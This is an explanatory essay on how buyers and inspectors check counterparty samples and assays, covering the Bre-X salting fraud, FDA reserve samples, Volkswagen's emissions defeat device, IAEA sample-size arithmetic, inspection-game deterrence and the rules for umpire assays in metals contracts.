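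Under *Sample requirements; general*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a sample for a lot inspection counts as representative only if official personnel obtain it in the prescribed size and manner and protect it from manipulation and substitution. If a sample does not meet these requirements, its owner can still request an inspection, but only as a submitted sample.

eCFR's *Sampling provisions by level of service* also allows a compromise in which a licensed warehouseman takes the sample and sends it to the inspectors. He could lose his licence for sampling dishonestly, but he also has a reason to please his customers. The type of inspection also limits any later appeal. On a lot inspection, the owner can ask for a new sample if practicable. On a submitted or warehouseman's sample, the inspectors re-examine the portion they kept on file, so an appeal can correct their mistakes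 but not a bad sample.

Bre-X's investors had the equivalent of thousands of submitted-sample results and treated them as a lot inspection. A checker who wants an actual lot inspection has four options.

### Watching the counterparty take the sample

The checker can send a witness to watch the counterparty take the sample, as the Don David contract allows the mine to do. The witness should inspect the tools and containers while they are empty, choose the moment of sampling if the process allows it, take away a portion of the sample, and seal and sign the containers afterwards.

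An expert's visit takes a few days and some travel, and it suits material that only the counterparty can handle, such as molten metal at a refinery. But a counterparty can follow the rules only on the day of the visit, so a single visit is weak evidence about a year of shipments.

The bigger weakness is that the witness may leave too early. Barrick, Placer Dome, Teck and several other mining companies sent people to Busang, and whatever drilling they watched was probably genuine. If Strathcona was right about Samarinda, a witness would have had to travel on the barge with the sample bags and stay with them for weeks to catch any tampering.

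### Drawing at random

When the lot consists of many separate items, such as drums, bags or boxes of tablets, the checker can let the counterparty supply all of them and then pick some by chance. The order of the steps matters. The counterparty first gives every item a number and hands over the list, and the checker counts the items to confirm that none are missing from it. Only then do the two sides draw the numbers, for example by throwing dice in front of each other. The checker collects the chosen items immediately. A fixed rule such as "every tenth drum" is much weaker, since the counterparty can fill those drums with better material. (Test questions that an AI developer has not seen depend on surprise in the same way.)

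The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on this method in bioequivalence studies, which compare how the body absorbs a new version of a drug, usually a generic, and an approved one. The sponsor, normally the manufacturer, supplies both products to the facility running the study. Some of each goes into reserve so the FDA can later check what participants received. If the sponsor chose the reserve samples, it could set aside its ordinary product and send something better for the study.

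The FDA introduced reserve samples in 1990 to deter bias and fraud. Under the procedure in FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), the sponsor ships the whole supply without separating out a reserve. The testing facility picks the reserve at random from each shipment before dosing begins, and the facility, not the sponsor, stores it. Regulations require reserve samples to be kept, but most of this guidance, including the detailed advice on drawing them, is a non-binding draft.

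The draw costs little beyond the extra product and years of storage, but it often doesn't happen. FDA inspectors frequently find no reserve samples at the testing site, often because the site has sent them back to the sponsor. At other sites, the sponsor or a packaging company has already assigned each package to a participant, so the site has nothing to choose from. Some doctors who run studies in their own clinics don't realise that the rule applies to them.

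Even a perfect random draw can select only from the supply that arrived. If a manufacturer makes one unusually good batch for the study, both the shipment and the reserve come entirely from that batch. In the Busang case, a random draw at the laboratory door would have failed for the same reason, however many bags the checker took, because all of them had come through Samarinda.

A random check works better when the tampering is uneven. The Canadian company Noranda planned to pay up to $16 million for Karpa Springs, an Australian gold project, but one of its geologists grew suspicious of the coarse gold in the samples. His colleagues' random checks did not match the reported results, and Noranda refused to complete the purchase after the leftover sample material disappeared. A court later convicted three prospectors of fraud.

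### Taking a parallel sample

Freeport and Strathcona took their own samples at the locations where Bre-X claimed to have taken its samples. To do this, the checker needs the exact location and direction of the original sample, its own crew and equipment, and control of the material all the way to the laboratory. It helps to copy the counterparty's method as closely as possible, as Strathcona did, because the counterparty can blame any difference in procedure for a difference in results. Strathcona wisely departed from Bre-X's method in one respect, keeping half of each core so that anyone who doubted Strathcona's results could check them.

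A parallel sample protects against tampering at earlier stages than a witness or a random draw can, because the counterparty never touches it. It is also expensive and slow, since the checker has to pay for drilling and wait for the results. Strathcona first met Bre-X's representatives on 19 March 1997, and CNNfn's *No gold at Bre-X site* (1997) reported Strathcona's findings on 5 May, nearly seven weeks later, which was quick for a project on which Bre-X had spent more than three years.

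If the counterparty has kept half of its core, the checker can often test that half instead of drilling. Barrick did not redrill the Pierina deposit in Peru when it bought Arequipa Resources in 1996, because Arequipa had kept its split core for independent testing. Adding gold to solid core is much harder than adding it to crushed rock. But the counterparty holds the spare half and can lose it. Core went missing in at least one other salting scandal, at Tapin Copper.

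A counterparty can defeat a parallel sample most easily by refusing access. Freeport's chairman, Jim Bob Moffett, said that Bre-X had controlled Busang for three years without letting anyone drill independently. A counterparty that does allow drilling can still tamper with the new samples, or blame a disagreement on natural variation, which is why one twin hole is rarely enough. A parallel sample is also impossible once the original material is gone, as when a refiner has already processed the doré.

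### Buying the product on the open market

A checker can buy the product as an ordinary customer, without the manufacturer's permission. The checker should buy from several sellers and, if possible, several production batches, using a name the manufacturer won't recognise, then keep the receipts and seal each item until the test. This is usually the cheapest way to get an independent sample of a mass-produced article, but it doesn't work for an ore body or a shipment that never goes on sale.

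The checker also has to control the test conditions, as Volkswagen's diesel cars show. In the first half of 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested two Volkswagens and a BMW, all diesels, for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They used rented and borrowed cars, so no manufacturer had a chance to prepare them. The two Volkswagens met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, where their wheels turned on rollers as in the official test. The researchers then fitted portable instruments and drove the cars on ordinary roads in California, where one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it difficult to attribute the Volkswagens' emissions to the instruments or the traffic.

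Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. That month the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company of installing software that recognised an official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down at other times.

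The researchers used independently obtained cars from the start, and those cars still passed in the laboratory. Buying a product independently prevents the manufacturer from picking a good specimen, but it doesn't prevent the product from behaving differently under test. To detect that, the checker also has to measure the product in ordinary use, in conditions the manufacturer could not have programmed it to recognise.

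A manufacturer can defeat a market purchase more simply by improving new production once it hears about the testing, or by selling a better version where testers shop. It can also claim that a bad specimen was counterfeit, worn out or badly stored, so the checker should buy more than one and keep some unopened.

### Choosing among the four

The options differ mainly in how early they give the checker control and whether the counterparty has to cooperate. It makes sense to consider them in this order:

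1. **Find the earliest point where the counterparty could change the result.** For Bre-X this was somewhere between the drill and the laboratory, so any check that began with crushed core was too late. An option that starts after this point is not worth paying for, however cheap it is.
2. **If the product is on sale, buy it.** Test it under the official conditions to see whether the counterparty's figure is reproducible, and then in ordinary use.
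3. **If it isn't on sale but the original source still exists, ask for a parallel sample.** Start with intact material that the counterparty has kept, if there is any, because this costs less than drilling. Choose the most promising places to test whether the claim is true at all, and random places to estimate an average.
4. **If neither is possible and the lot consists of separate items, draw at random.** Get the complete list first, and collect the items as soon as the numbers are known. If the counterparty could have prepared the entire lot for the test, go back to step 3 or arrange to witness production.
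5. **If only the counterparty can take the sample, send a witness.** Choose the days of the visits at random, and have the witness stay with the sample until it reaches the laboratory.
6. **If the counterparty refuses all of these, treat its figure as a submitted-sample result.** There can be honest reasons for refusing, since exploration companies don't like to show competitors what they have found. A buyer can offer to keep the results confidential, and withhold payment until it has drilled its own holes.

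## How much to check, and when a difference counts

A checker who can draw bars at random, or drill beside the seller's holes, still has to decide how many checks to pay for and how much disagreement to tolerate. Too few checks can easily miss a handful of falsified items, and a checker who tolerates too little disagreement will waste money and goodwill disputing ordinary variation.

### How many items to check

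The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to confirm that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium each container holds, and the inspectors have time to measure only some of the containers. A thief can empty a container and leave its record unchanged. The IAEA (2022) notes in its safeguards glossary that inspectors can discover this only by measuring the containers he emptied.

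Suppose a store has *N* = 300 cans, each holding 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. To get that much, a thief has to empty *r* = 10 cans. The inspectors pick *n* cans at random, so any one emptied can has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping them. If the cans escaped independently of each other, the chance that all ten escape would be that figure multiplied by itself ten times. The inspectors decide how large a chance of missing everything they can accept, call it β, and set the two equal:

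(1 − *n*/*N*)^*r* = β

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*r*))

For β = 0.05, the tenth root of β is 0.741. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.259, and 300 × 0.259 is 77.7, so the inspectors have to measure 78 cans.

The chances of missing each emptied can aren't quite independent. If one emptied can is missed, the same 78 picks are spread over the remaining 299 cans, so the next emptied can is slightly more likely to be picked. The formula therefore gives slightly more checks than necessary. The exact chance of missing all ten emptied cans with 78 checks is 222/300 × 221/299 × 220/298 and so on for ten terms, or 4.7%, and 77 checks would have been enough. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the agency's formula as an approximation of this kind. It is good enough for most purposes, and anyone can work it out on a pocket calculator.

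| Emptied cans among 300 | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 285 |
| 3 | 62 | 190 |
| 10 | 21 | 78 |
| 30 | 7 | 29 |

If the share of false items stays the same, the size of the lot has little effect on the number of checks needed. Finding one of 100 emptied cans among 3,000 takes 89 checks, not many more than finding one of ten among 300. But if the thief still needs to empty only ten cans, the larger store requires 777 checks because those ten are hidden among many more full ones.

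The checker therefore has to set *r* to the number of items the counterparty would need to falsify for the fraud to matter. A scrap dealer who gets 300 settlement sheets a year from a refiner might accept losing less than $20,000. If one false sheet can cost him about $2,000, *r* is 10 and he should check 78 sheets, but if one can cost him $20,000, *r* is 1 and he has to check nearly all of them.

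The formula assumes that all the cans hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when they don't and the thief empties the fullest ones so that he needs as few as possible. If eight of the 300 cans held a kilogram each, he would need only those eight, and the inspectors would have to measure 94 cans instead of 78. A simple remedy is to sort the cans by how much they hold and check the fuller ones more heavily.

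A thief can also take a little from many cans, in which case the inspectors need fewer checks but each check must be more accurate. The IAEA distinguishes a gross defect, where most or all of the material is gone, from a partial defect, where some remains, and a bias defect, where only a small fraction is missing. Taking 10% from each of 100 cans also yields 8 kilograms. The inspectors would need only nine checks to pick one of those cans, but an instrument with a random error of 5% would often miss the 10% loss.

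In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann have inspectors measure many items with a quick, crude instrument to find emptied cans, and progressively fewer items with more sensitive instruments to find slightly depleted ones. If a check detects a falsified item only with probability *q*, the required number of checks rises from *n* to *n*/*q*. With *q* = 0.8, the inspectors need 98 checks instead of 78.

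### What a clean result shows

Suppose the inspectors planned 78 checks, had time for 60, and found nothing wrong. They can first work out how likely the inspection was to catch a thief who had emptied ten cans. The chance that 60 checks would miss all ten was about 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or 11%, so the chance of catching the thief was about 89%. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022) study calculations like this, which assess an inspection after it has taken place.

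Checks that find no false items still put an upper bound on the share of false items in the lot. In a large lot where a share *p* of the items is false, the chance that 60 random checks find none of them is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, which is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation, here about 5%. In a store of 300 cans, 60 checks cover a fifth of the lot, and the bound is a little lower, at 13 cans or 4.3%. The same arithmetic applies when someone re-grades 60 random transcripts from an AI developer's test and agrees with every grade.

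This bound means that if 5% or more of the items were false, a result this clean would be unusual. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that fewer than 5% are false, since that would also depend on how much the checker trusted the counterparty beforehand. The same test could easily miss a smaller fraud. If three of the 300 cans are empty, about half of all inspections with 60 checks will find none of them. To bring the bound down to 1% in a large lot, the checker needs about 300 clean checks.

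The calculation also requires that the items be chosen at random and that the check would detect a false one. If the operator suggested which 60 cans to open, the bound would not hold. At Busang, 60 repeat assays of the salted core could all have confirmed Bre-X's figures.

If one of the 60 checks fails, the upper bound for a large lot rises to 7.7%, but the reason for the failure matters more than that number. If the cause is a mislabelled can or a typing error, the checker can reasonably treat it as an ordinary mistake and include it in the estimate. But if somebody emptied a can without changing the record, they may well have done the same elsewhere. The sensible response then is to investigate, and to stop relying on the operator's other records in the meantime.

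### Making cheating unprofitable

The IAEA's glossary gives a 50% chance of detection as an example of how intensively inspectors might check fresh reactor fuel. That chance can be enough to deter a thief who has much more to lose than to gain.

Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the models that followed, in which an inspector with limited resources faces somebody who may profit from breaking the rules. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes such inspections from ordinary quality control, where faults come from causes such as worn machines rather than from an adversary who might cheat only when nobody is checking.

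In the simplest version, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out, honest behaviour gains the inspected party nothing. Cheating gains it *d* if nobody notices and costs it *b* if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *P*, cheating brings on average

(1 − *P*)*d* − *Pb*

This is negative, and honesty therefore pays better, when

*P* > *d*/(*b* + *d*)

Suppose a refiner can gain $2,500 by under-reporting a 20-kilogram bar by 0.20 percentage points. If the mine finds out, the refiner has to repay the money and loses future business worth $50,000. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the chance of detection has to exceed 2,500/52,500, or 4.8%, so the mine has to check about one bar in 21 if its checks are reliable. At that rate, the refiner gains $2,500 on each of 20 bars, on average, before it is caught, which equals the $50,000 it then loses. If a check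 catches only half of such shortfalls because the assays scatter, the mine has to check about one bar in ten.

How often the mine must detect cheating to make it unprofitable depends heavily on the penalty. If the refiner only has to repay what it took, *b*, the penalty on top of repayment, is zero, and the mine would have to detect every case. A contract that only corrects errors therefore does almost nothing to deter deliberate ones. If *b* equals the gain, a 50% chance of detection is enough to remove the expected profit. Negotiating a larger penalty is often cheaper than paying for more assays.

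The mine might not keep checking, though. Avenhaus considers the same problem for bus and train passengers. A passenger either pays a €3 fare or risks a €60 fine, and the two choices cost the same on average if inspectors check one trip in twenty. (This is the same rule as before, since a dodger gains €3 if not caught and is €57 worse off than an honest passenger if caught.) But if everybody pays, the transport company is wasting money on inspectors and would like to dismiss them, and once it does, passengers have no financial reason to pay.

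Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both choose at random, each at a rate that depends on the other side's stakes. The company checks with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. Passengers dodge with a probability equal to the cost of one check divided by the fine, because at that rate the fines just cover the cost of the inspectors. If a check costs €1.50 and the fine is €60, passengers dodge on one trip in forty.

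In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus reports that the checking rate there was close to the rate his model recommends. He suspects that the fines fell short because the inspections weren't fully random and habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. Revenue from fines is a poor measure of deterrence, since perfect deterrence would bring in no fines.

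A mine whose checks find nothing wrong for three years is also tempted to stop checking, and a refiner that expects it to stop has a reason to cheat in the fourth year. The mine can avoid this by committing to future checks in advance. For example, the contract can require that one bar in ten go to an outside laboratory whatever previous checks found, with the bars drawn by dice after the refiner has reported its results. The mine should announce the rate but not the bars. Avenhaus shows that credibly announcing an inspection strategy can, in some cases, make honesty the best choice for a party that would otherwise cheat part of the time.

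False alarms weaken the deterrent. If an honest refiner has a chance α of facing a false accusation that costs it *f*, honesty costs it α*f* on average, and the required chance of detection rises to (*d* + α*f*)/(*b* + *d*). With a 5% chance per bar of a false alarm that costs $10,000, the required chance rises from 4.8% to 5.7%. The increase is small here but grows quickly if the mine objects to every small difference, because a refiner that is often accused even when honest has less to lose by cheating.

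The number for *b* is the weakest part of the model. A refiner that is the only one within a thousand kilometres may know that the mine can't leave. An employee who steals may not care what his employer loses. The mine can make *d* more accurate by sorting the lots, and Avenhaus notes that more effort should go where cheating is more profitable. For the penalty, it is prudent to count only what the contract and the courts can impose.

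### When two assays differ

Two honest laboratories almost never report exactly the same number, so the parties to an assay exchange agree on a splitting limit. They settle on the mean of the two results if the difference is within this limit, and otherwise turn to a third laboratory, called the umpire.

A reasonable limit is one that honest laboratories rarely exceed by chance. Suppose the refiner runs *n*₁ assays and the mine runs *n*₂, and that single assays in both laboratories have a standard deviation *S*. The variances of the two means, *S*²/*n*₁ and *S*²/*n*₂, add up to the variance of the difference, so the limit is

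*t* × *S* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table. It depends on how many assays went into estimating *S* and how often the parties will tolerate a false alarm. If both laboratories run four assays and tolerate a false alarm in 5% of exchanges, *t* is 2.45. With *S* = 0.05 percentage points, the limit is 2.45 × 0.05 × 0.707, or 0.087 percentage points.

Murray takes this formula from a 2015 conference paper by Forrest, Hinds and Theron. He says that parties usually negotiate the limit instead, often basing it on old contracts and giving little thought to what the laboratories can achieve. He applied the formula to the two mines whose doré Asahi Refining compared. Both mines had a negotiated limit of 0.10%, equal to about 2.5 troy ounces of gold.

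| | High-arsenic doré | Low-arsenic doré |
|---|---|---|
| Lots that went to an umpire under the 0.10% limit | 27% | 5% |
| Limit calculated from the scatter | 0.32% | 0.064% |
| Projected share going to an umpire under that limit | 8% | 12% |

So the 0.10% limit was too strict for one mine's arsenic-rich doré, where many of the umpire cases probably arose only because the material was difficult. It was too loose for the other mine's clean doré, where a difference of 0.08% would be a good reason to look more closely but led to automatic settlement under the contract.

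Murray treats the calculated limits as guidelines, with good reason. The formula assumes that the two laboratories have the same scatter, that neither is biased, and that both run the number of assays used in the calculation. But Murray doesn't expect the customer or the umpire to run as many extra assays as Asahi did on the arsenic-rich lots. He also reports that Asahi won 80% of its umpire cases on the arsenic-rich doré and 86% on the clean doré, which suggests to him that the refiner's laboratory and the mines' laboratories weren't equally good. These are a refiner's own figures, and LBMA says the presentations in its conference archive are not peer reviewed.

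If Murray used the usual 5% level, only about 5% of honest exchanges should exceed the calculated limits, yet he projects umpire rates of 8% and 12%. This is probably because *S* comes from repeat assays within a laboratory and is therefore too small. Those repeats don't include any steady difference between the laboratories or between the pins each received.

For the arsenic-rich doré, the differences also don't follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve that the formula assumes. If 27% of the differences exceed 0.10%, fewer than one in a thousand should exceed 0.32% under a normal curve centred on zero, but Murray projects 8%. Presumably the differences were fairly small for most lots and very large for a few, perhaps because the metal had separated in the melt. Murray recommends concentrating on better sampling, which would help with those few lots, while a wider limit would not.

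A wide limit also costs money. On the arsenic-rich lots, 0.32% is about 8 ounces of gold, or roughly $15,000 at the 2023 price. If one party's laboratory is wrong by that amount in the party's favour and the two sides settle on the mean, the party gains half that amount, and the other side has no right to an umpire.

### The rule for fuel tests

The oil industry avoids the problem with *S* by estimating the scatter from round robins among many laboratories. The resulting figure, the reproducibility *R*, includes the differences between laboratories, which *S* does not. If two competent laboratories each test the same fuel once, their results should differ by more than *R* only one time in twenty.

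The international standard ISO 4259-2 uses *R* to interpret test results. Its second edition came out in June (ISO, 2026), and a public draft of that edition, *Petroleum and related products* (ISO, 2025), explains the procedure. If a supplier's result and a customer's result differ by no more than *R*, both are acceptable and their average becomes the estimate. If they differ by more, both are suspect, and each laboratory must produce at least three further acceptable results.

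A separate rule applies when one party has a single result and wants to know whether the fuel meets a specification. The customer can say with 95% confidence that the fuel fails only if the result is outside the specification by more than 0.59*R*. To be 95% confident that the fuel passes, the supplier needs its own result to be inside the limit by at least 0.59*R*. A one-sided test at 95% needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations of a single result. *R* is defined as 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, of those standard deviations, so the margin is 1.645/2.77, or 0.59, of *R*.

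ISO illustrates this with petrol that must have an octane number of at least 95.0. *R* is 0.7, so 0.59*R* is 0.41. The supplier measures 95.1 and the customer 94.7. The customer's result is below the specification by less than 0.41, so it doesn't prove that the petrol fails. The two results differ by 0.4, which is less than *R*, so both are acceptable and their average, 94.9, is the estimate. If the customer still objects, each side repeats the test three times. In the example, the new averages are 95.07 and 94.90, which combine to 94.985. ISO rounds this to 95.0, so the petrol passes.

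According to ExxonMobil, which sells marine fuel, disputes usually start when a supplier's certificate shows a pass and a customer's test shows a failure. The rule prevents arguments about meaningless differences, but it also means that a supplier whose petrol is always slightly below specification will often pass. If the true octane number is 94.8, a single test by the customer has only about a 20% chance of giving a result below 94.59, the point at which the customer can claim a proven failure.

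ISO recommends looking at several batches together. Five results in a row below the specification limit are strong evidence that at least one batch fails, even if each is within 0.59*R* of the limit. Petrol exactly on the limit has an even chance of testing below it, so the probability of five such results in a row is only 1 in 32.

The standard has two requirements that a gold refiner and a mine would find hard to meet. Both laboratories have to show that their methods are under control and free from bias, for instance by taking part in proficiency tests. The rules are also meant for products that are homogeneous, as petrol usually is. Ore and scrap are usually less uniform, and ISO warns that anyone applying the rules to such products must investigate carefully first.

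### A small bias that stays within the limit

Looking at results together is also the best way to find a steady bias in an assay exchange. Suppose that over years of exchanges, the differences between a mine's assays and its refiner's have had a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. The parties set the splitting limit at 0.20 points, which random error alone exceeds about 5% of the time. If the refiner starts reading 0.03 points low, the share of lots beyond the limit rises from about 5% to 6%, which nobody will notice. Because the parties settle on the mean of the two assays, the mine loses half of the 0.03 points on nearly every lot. On 1,200 kilograms of doré a year, that is 180 grams of gold, worth about $11,000.

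The IAEA also worries about the removal of many small amounts of nuclear material that add up to a significant quantity, which it calls protracted diversion. To detect it, the agency looks at trends over time and at the cumulative difference between the amounts shippers report sending and receivers report getting.

The mine can do this with a paired test. For each lot, it subtracts the refiner's result from its own. The gold content of the lot cancels out, so rich and poor lots can go into the same calculation. If neither laboratory is biased relative to the other, the average difference should be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.10/√*n* after *n* lots. The mine then divides the average by its standard error and concludes that there is a bias if the ratio exceeds about 1.65. This is a one-sided test at the 5% level, so if there is no bias, the mine will raise a false alarm one time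 in twenty.

How many lots does it need? It should have a good chance, say 90%, of noticing a bias of 0.03 points. For this, the bias has to be 1.645 standard errors to reach the threshold and another 1.282 to clear it nine times out of ten:

*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.10/0.03)² = 95.2

So the mine needs about 96 lots. The standard error is then 0.0102 points, and an average shortfall of more than 0.017 points counts as evidence of a bias. Averaging over this many lots makes it fairly easy to detect a shortfall much too small to notice in any single lot.

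The number of lots needed to detect a bias is inversely proportional to the square of the bias. A bias of 0.06 points takes about 24 lots to detect, and one of 0.015 points takes 381. A mine that ships two lots a week has 96 results within a year, but one that ships ten lots a year would need almost a decade to get that many. The smaller shipper could run more assays per lot to reduce the scatter, or pool its results with those of other mines that use the same refiner. Pooling works only if the refiner's bias is similar for all of them, so a refiner that cheats only its smallest customers would be harder to detect this way.

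The mine should decide beforehand how many lots to include. If it instead repeats the test after every shipment and stops at the first significant result, random differences alone will eventually lead it to accuse an honest refiner. It should also look separately at lots with very large differences, because a single lot in which the laboratories differ by one percentage point moves the average of 96 lots by 0.01 percentage points, a third of the bias that the mine is looking for.

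A less obvious problem is that lots measured around the same time can share an error. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random errors from short-term systematic errors, which stay the same for a while and then change, for example when a laboratory recalibrates its balance. Suppose the mine collects its 96 lots over two years, and all lots in the same quarter share a calibration error with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. There are then only eight independent calibration errors to average, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 12%. Comparing quarterly averages instead of single lots avoids the extra false alarms but makes the test less sensitive.

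A significant result shows that the two laboratories disagree consistently, but the mine's laboratory may be the one that is wrong, and there may be no dishonesty on either side. Both laboratories can assay the same certified reference material to see whose results are off. To find a difference of 0.03 points, each has to repeat the assay enough times to bring its random error well below that. If a single assay has a standard deviation of 0.05 points, 25 repeats give a standard error of 0.01 points. The uncertainty of the certified value also has to be no more than 0.01 points.

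## Settling a disagreement: exchange, umpire and costs

A mine that has compared 96 lots may know that its refiner's assays read low, but it still needs a figure for the lot it is selling today. The metals trade gets that figure from the assay exchange, a procedure both sides accept before either knows its results. The exchange gives the buyer a number to pay on and makes the side that looks more wrong pay for any dispute, but it doesn't establish which laboratory is right.

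### The steps of an exchange

In the version that Esbensen and Vogel describe, the primary sample is split three ways, for the seller, the buyer and a possible umpire. The seller and buyer each assay their own split and disclose their results at the same time. If the results differ by no more than the splitting limit, the parties settle on the mean. Otherwise, the umpire assays the third split, and the parties settle on the middle of the three results. The party whose result is further from the umpire's pays the umpire's fee.

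The third split is useful only if nobody has tampered with it, so it matters who keeps it. In Law Insider's *Glencore Contract No. 025.14.15839-P*, the Chinese inspection authority takes the sample at the port of discharge, and either the authority or an independent surveyor seals and keeps the umpire's sample. Under a clause in Law Insider's *Weighing, Sampling and Moisture Determination*, the buyer keeps both the reserve sample and the umpire's sample. The seller may attend the sampling, and should put its own seal on both before leaving.

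The laboratories also have to use the same method. A Thompson Creek Metals contract for copper concentrate, in Law Insider's *Method for Determining Final Analysis*, requires fire assays for gold and silver, corrected for the metal lost in the slag and in the porous cup, and gives the umpire the same instruction. Without this requirement, one laboratory might correct for the losses and the other might not, and the parties would pay an umpire to resolve a difference in method.

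Under the same contract, the parties exchange results lot by lot, by courier, within 60 days of sealing the samples. A party with a valid reason can ask for more time. If one side fails to send its results in time, the other side's assay becomes conclusive, so a seller can't avoid a disappointing result by withholding it.

Results that differ by more than the limit don't always go to the umpire. Several clauses in Law Insider's *Designation of Umpire Sample Clauses* give either party 20 days to refer the matter, and another gives 10. If neither does, the mean becomes binding, however far apart the results are. The parties can also agree to split the difference, which avoids the umpire's fee and the wait, according to Datamine's *Assay Rules*, the documentation for a mining software package.

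### Choosing the umpire

If a party could choose the umpire for each dispute, it would choose a laboratory whose results tend to favour it. Some contracts therefore list several laboratories and refer disputes "in rotation Lot by Lot, to one of the designated Umpires". Datamine's software can automatically assign the next laboratory on the list. It assigns all the metals in a lot to the same umpire because the sealed sample must not pass through several laboratories.

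When umpires rotate and only two are on the list, as in one of the clauses that Law Insider reproduces, both sides can work out which laboratory is next before they decide whether to refer the lot. Choosing the umpire at random after the referral would prevent this at no cost.

The large inspection companies also supervise sampling and run assays for buyers and sellers, so the umpire may already have worked on the shipment. One clause therefore excludes any laboratory that is "nominated as the Representative" of either party at the weighing and sampling, or that ran either party's exchange assay. A laboratory that watched the sampling has a reason to overlook anything odd in the sample, and one that ran the first assay would be checking its own work. The clause doesn't cover a laboratory's other business with the parties, so one that earns much of its income from either of them can still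 serve as umpire.

### A shipment of copper concentrate

Suppose a mine sells 10,000 dry tonnes of copper concentrate, the powder left after a plant removes most of the waste rock from the ore. The seller's laboratory finds 28.60% copper and the buyer's finds 28.20%. The difference of 0.40 percentage points exceeds the splitting limit of 0.30, so either side may call in an umpire. The umpire finds 28.35%.

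The middle result is 28.35%, so the buyer pays for 2,835 tonnes of copper. The seller's result is 0.25 percentage points from the umpire's and the buyer's is 0.15, so the seller pays the umpire's fee. (If the umpire had found exactly 28.40%, the two would have shared the fee under the Stillwater Mining contracts in Law Insider's *Cost of Umpire Assay*.) If they had instead settled on the mean of their two results, the buyer would have paid for 2,840 tonnes, five more.

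The Mongolian Stock Exchange's *Trading Advertisement for Forward Contract of Mining Products* (2026) gives a rough value for the five tonnes of copper. The state-owned Erdenet mine offered concentrate with 22.35% copper at an opening price of $3,005.92 per dry tonne. After a deduction of half a percentage point, the buyer pays for 21.85%, or about $13,760 per tonne of copper. Part of that price is for silver, so $13,000 is a reasonable round figure for the copper alone. At that price the five tonnes are worth $65,000, and a seller who insisted on the umpire would have lost that amount plus the fee.

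The middle value isn't the only possible rule. Datamine lists several others that a contract can use, and they give quite different results for the same assays:

| Rule | Umpire finds 28.35% | Umpire finds 28.10% |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the three results | 28.35% | 28.20% |
| Umpire's result | 28.35% | 28.10% |
| Whichever party is closest to the umpire | 28.20% | 28.20% |
| Mean of the umpire and the closest party | 28.275% | 28.15% |
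| Mean of buyer and seller | 28.40% | 28.40% |

Settling on the middle value prevents a stray umpire result from pushing the settlement outside the range between the two parties' figures. The closest-party rule is the harshest here. Compared with the mean, it loses the seller 20 tonnes, worth $260,000, even if its laboratory only made an honest error.

A real shipment of this size would contain many lots. Erdenet's inspectors sample about 500 wet tonnes at a time, and each lot could have its own exchange. Some contracts first compare the two sides' averages over the whole shipment and look at single lots only if the averages are too far apart. Random errors largely cancel in an average, so the limit for the average should be much tighter. For 20 equal lots, a limit of 0.30 points per lot corresponds to 0.30/√20, or 0.067 points, for the shipment. If the parties use 0.30 for both, a seller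 can overstate every lot by 0.20 points with little risk of the assays going to an umpire. Datamine's example uses a limit of one percentage point for two averages that differ by 0.01.

### What a party gains by shading its result

As long as the two results stay within the limit, half of whatever a party adds to its own result goes into the settlement. Suppose the concentrate contains 28.35% copper, and honest assays would give the seller 28.40% and the buyer 28.30%, so that they would settle on 28.35%. If the seller reports 28.55% instead, the difference is 0.25 points, still within the limit, and the mean rises to 28.425%. The seller gains 0.075 points, or 7.5 tonnes of copper worth $97,500.

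If the seller shades its result by a total of 0.25 points and reports 28.65%, the difference is 0.35 points and the lot can go to the umpire. An accurate umpire finds 28.35%, which settles the lot, so the seller gains nothing from the shading and pays the fee.

The seller who reported 28.65% ended up with the same settlement as an honest seller and lost only the fee, so Esbensen and Vogel seem too optimistic in considering a heavy punishment nearly certain for anyone who tries this. If the fee is, say, $2,000, then by the rule from inspection games in the previous section, shading is unprofitable only if the chance of going to the umpire exceeds 97,500/99,500, or 98%. For a lot of 500 tonnes, the same shading gains only $4,875, and the required chance falls to 71%. The fee therefore deters shading much better when the lots are small.

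Settling on the middle value slightly rewards gross exaggeration. If the seller reports an absurdly high figure, the middle of the three results is the higher of the buyer's and the umpire's. If both of those laboratories are honest and their random errors have a standard deviation *s* of 0.05 points, the higher result is on average *s*/√π, or 0.028 points, above the true value. On 10,000 tonnes that is worth about $37,000, far more than a $2,000 fee. Under the closest-party rule, the exaggerating seller would have to accept the buyer's result and would gain nothing on average. Buyers will soon refuse to deal with a seller who loses at umpire every time, and this probably restrains exaggeration more than the fee does.

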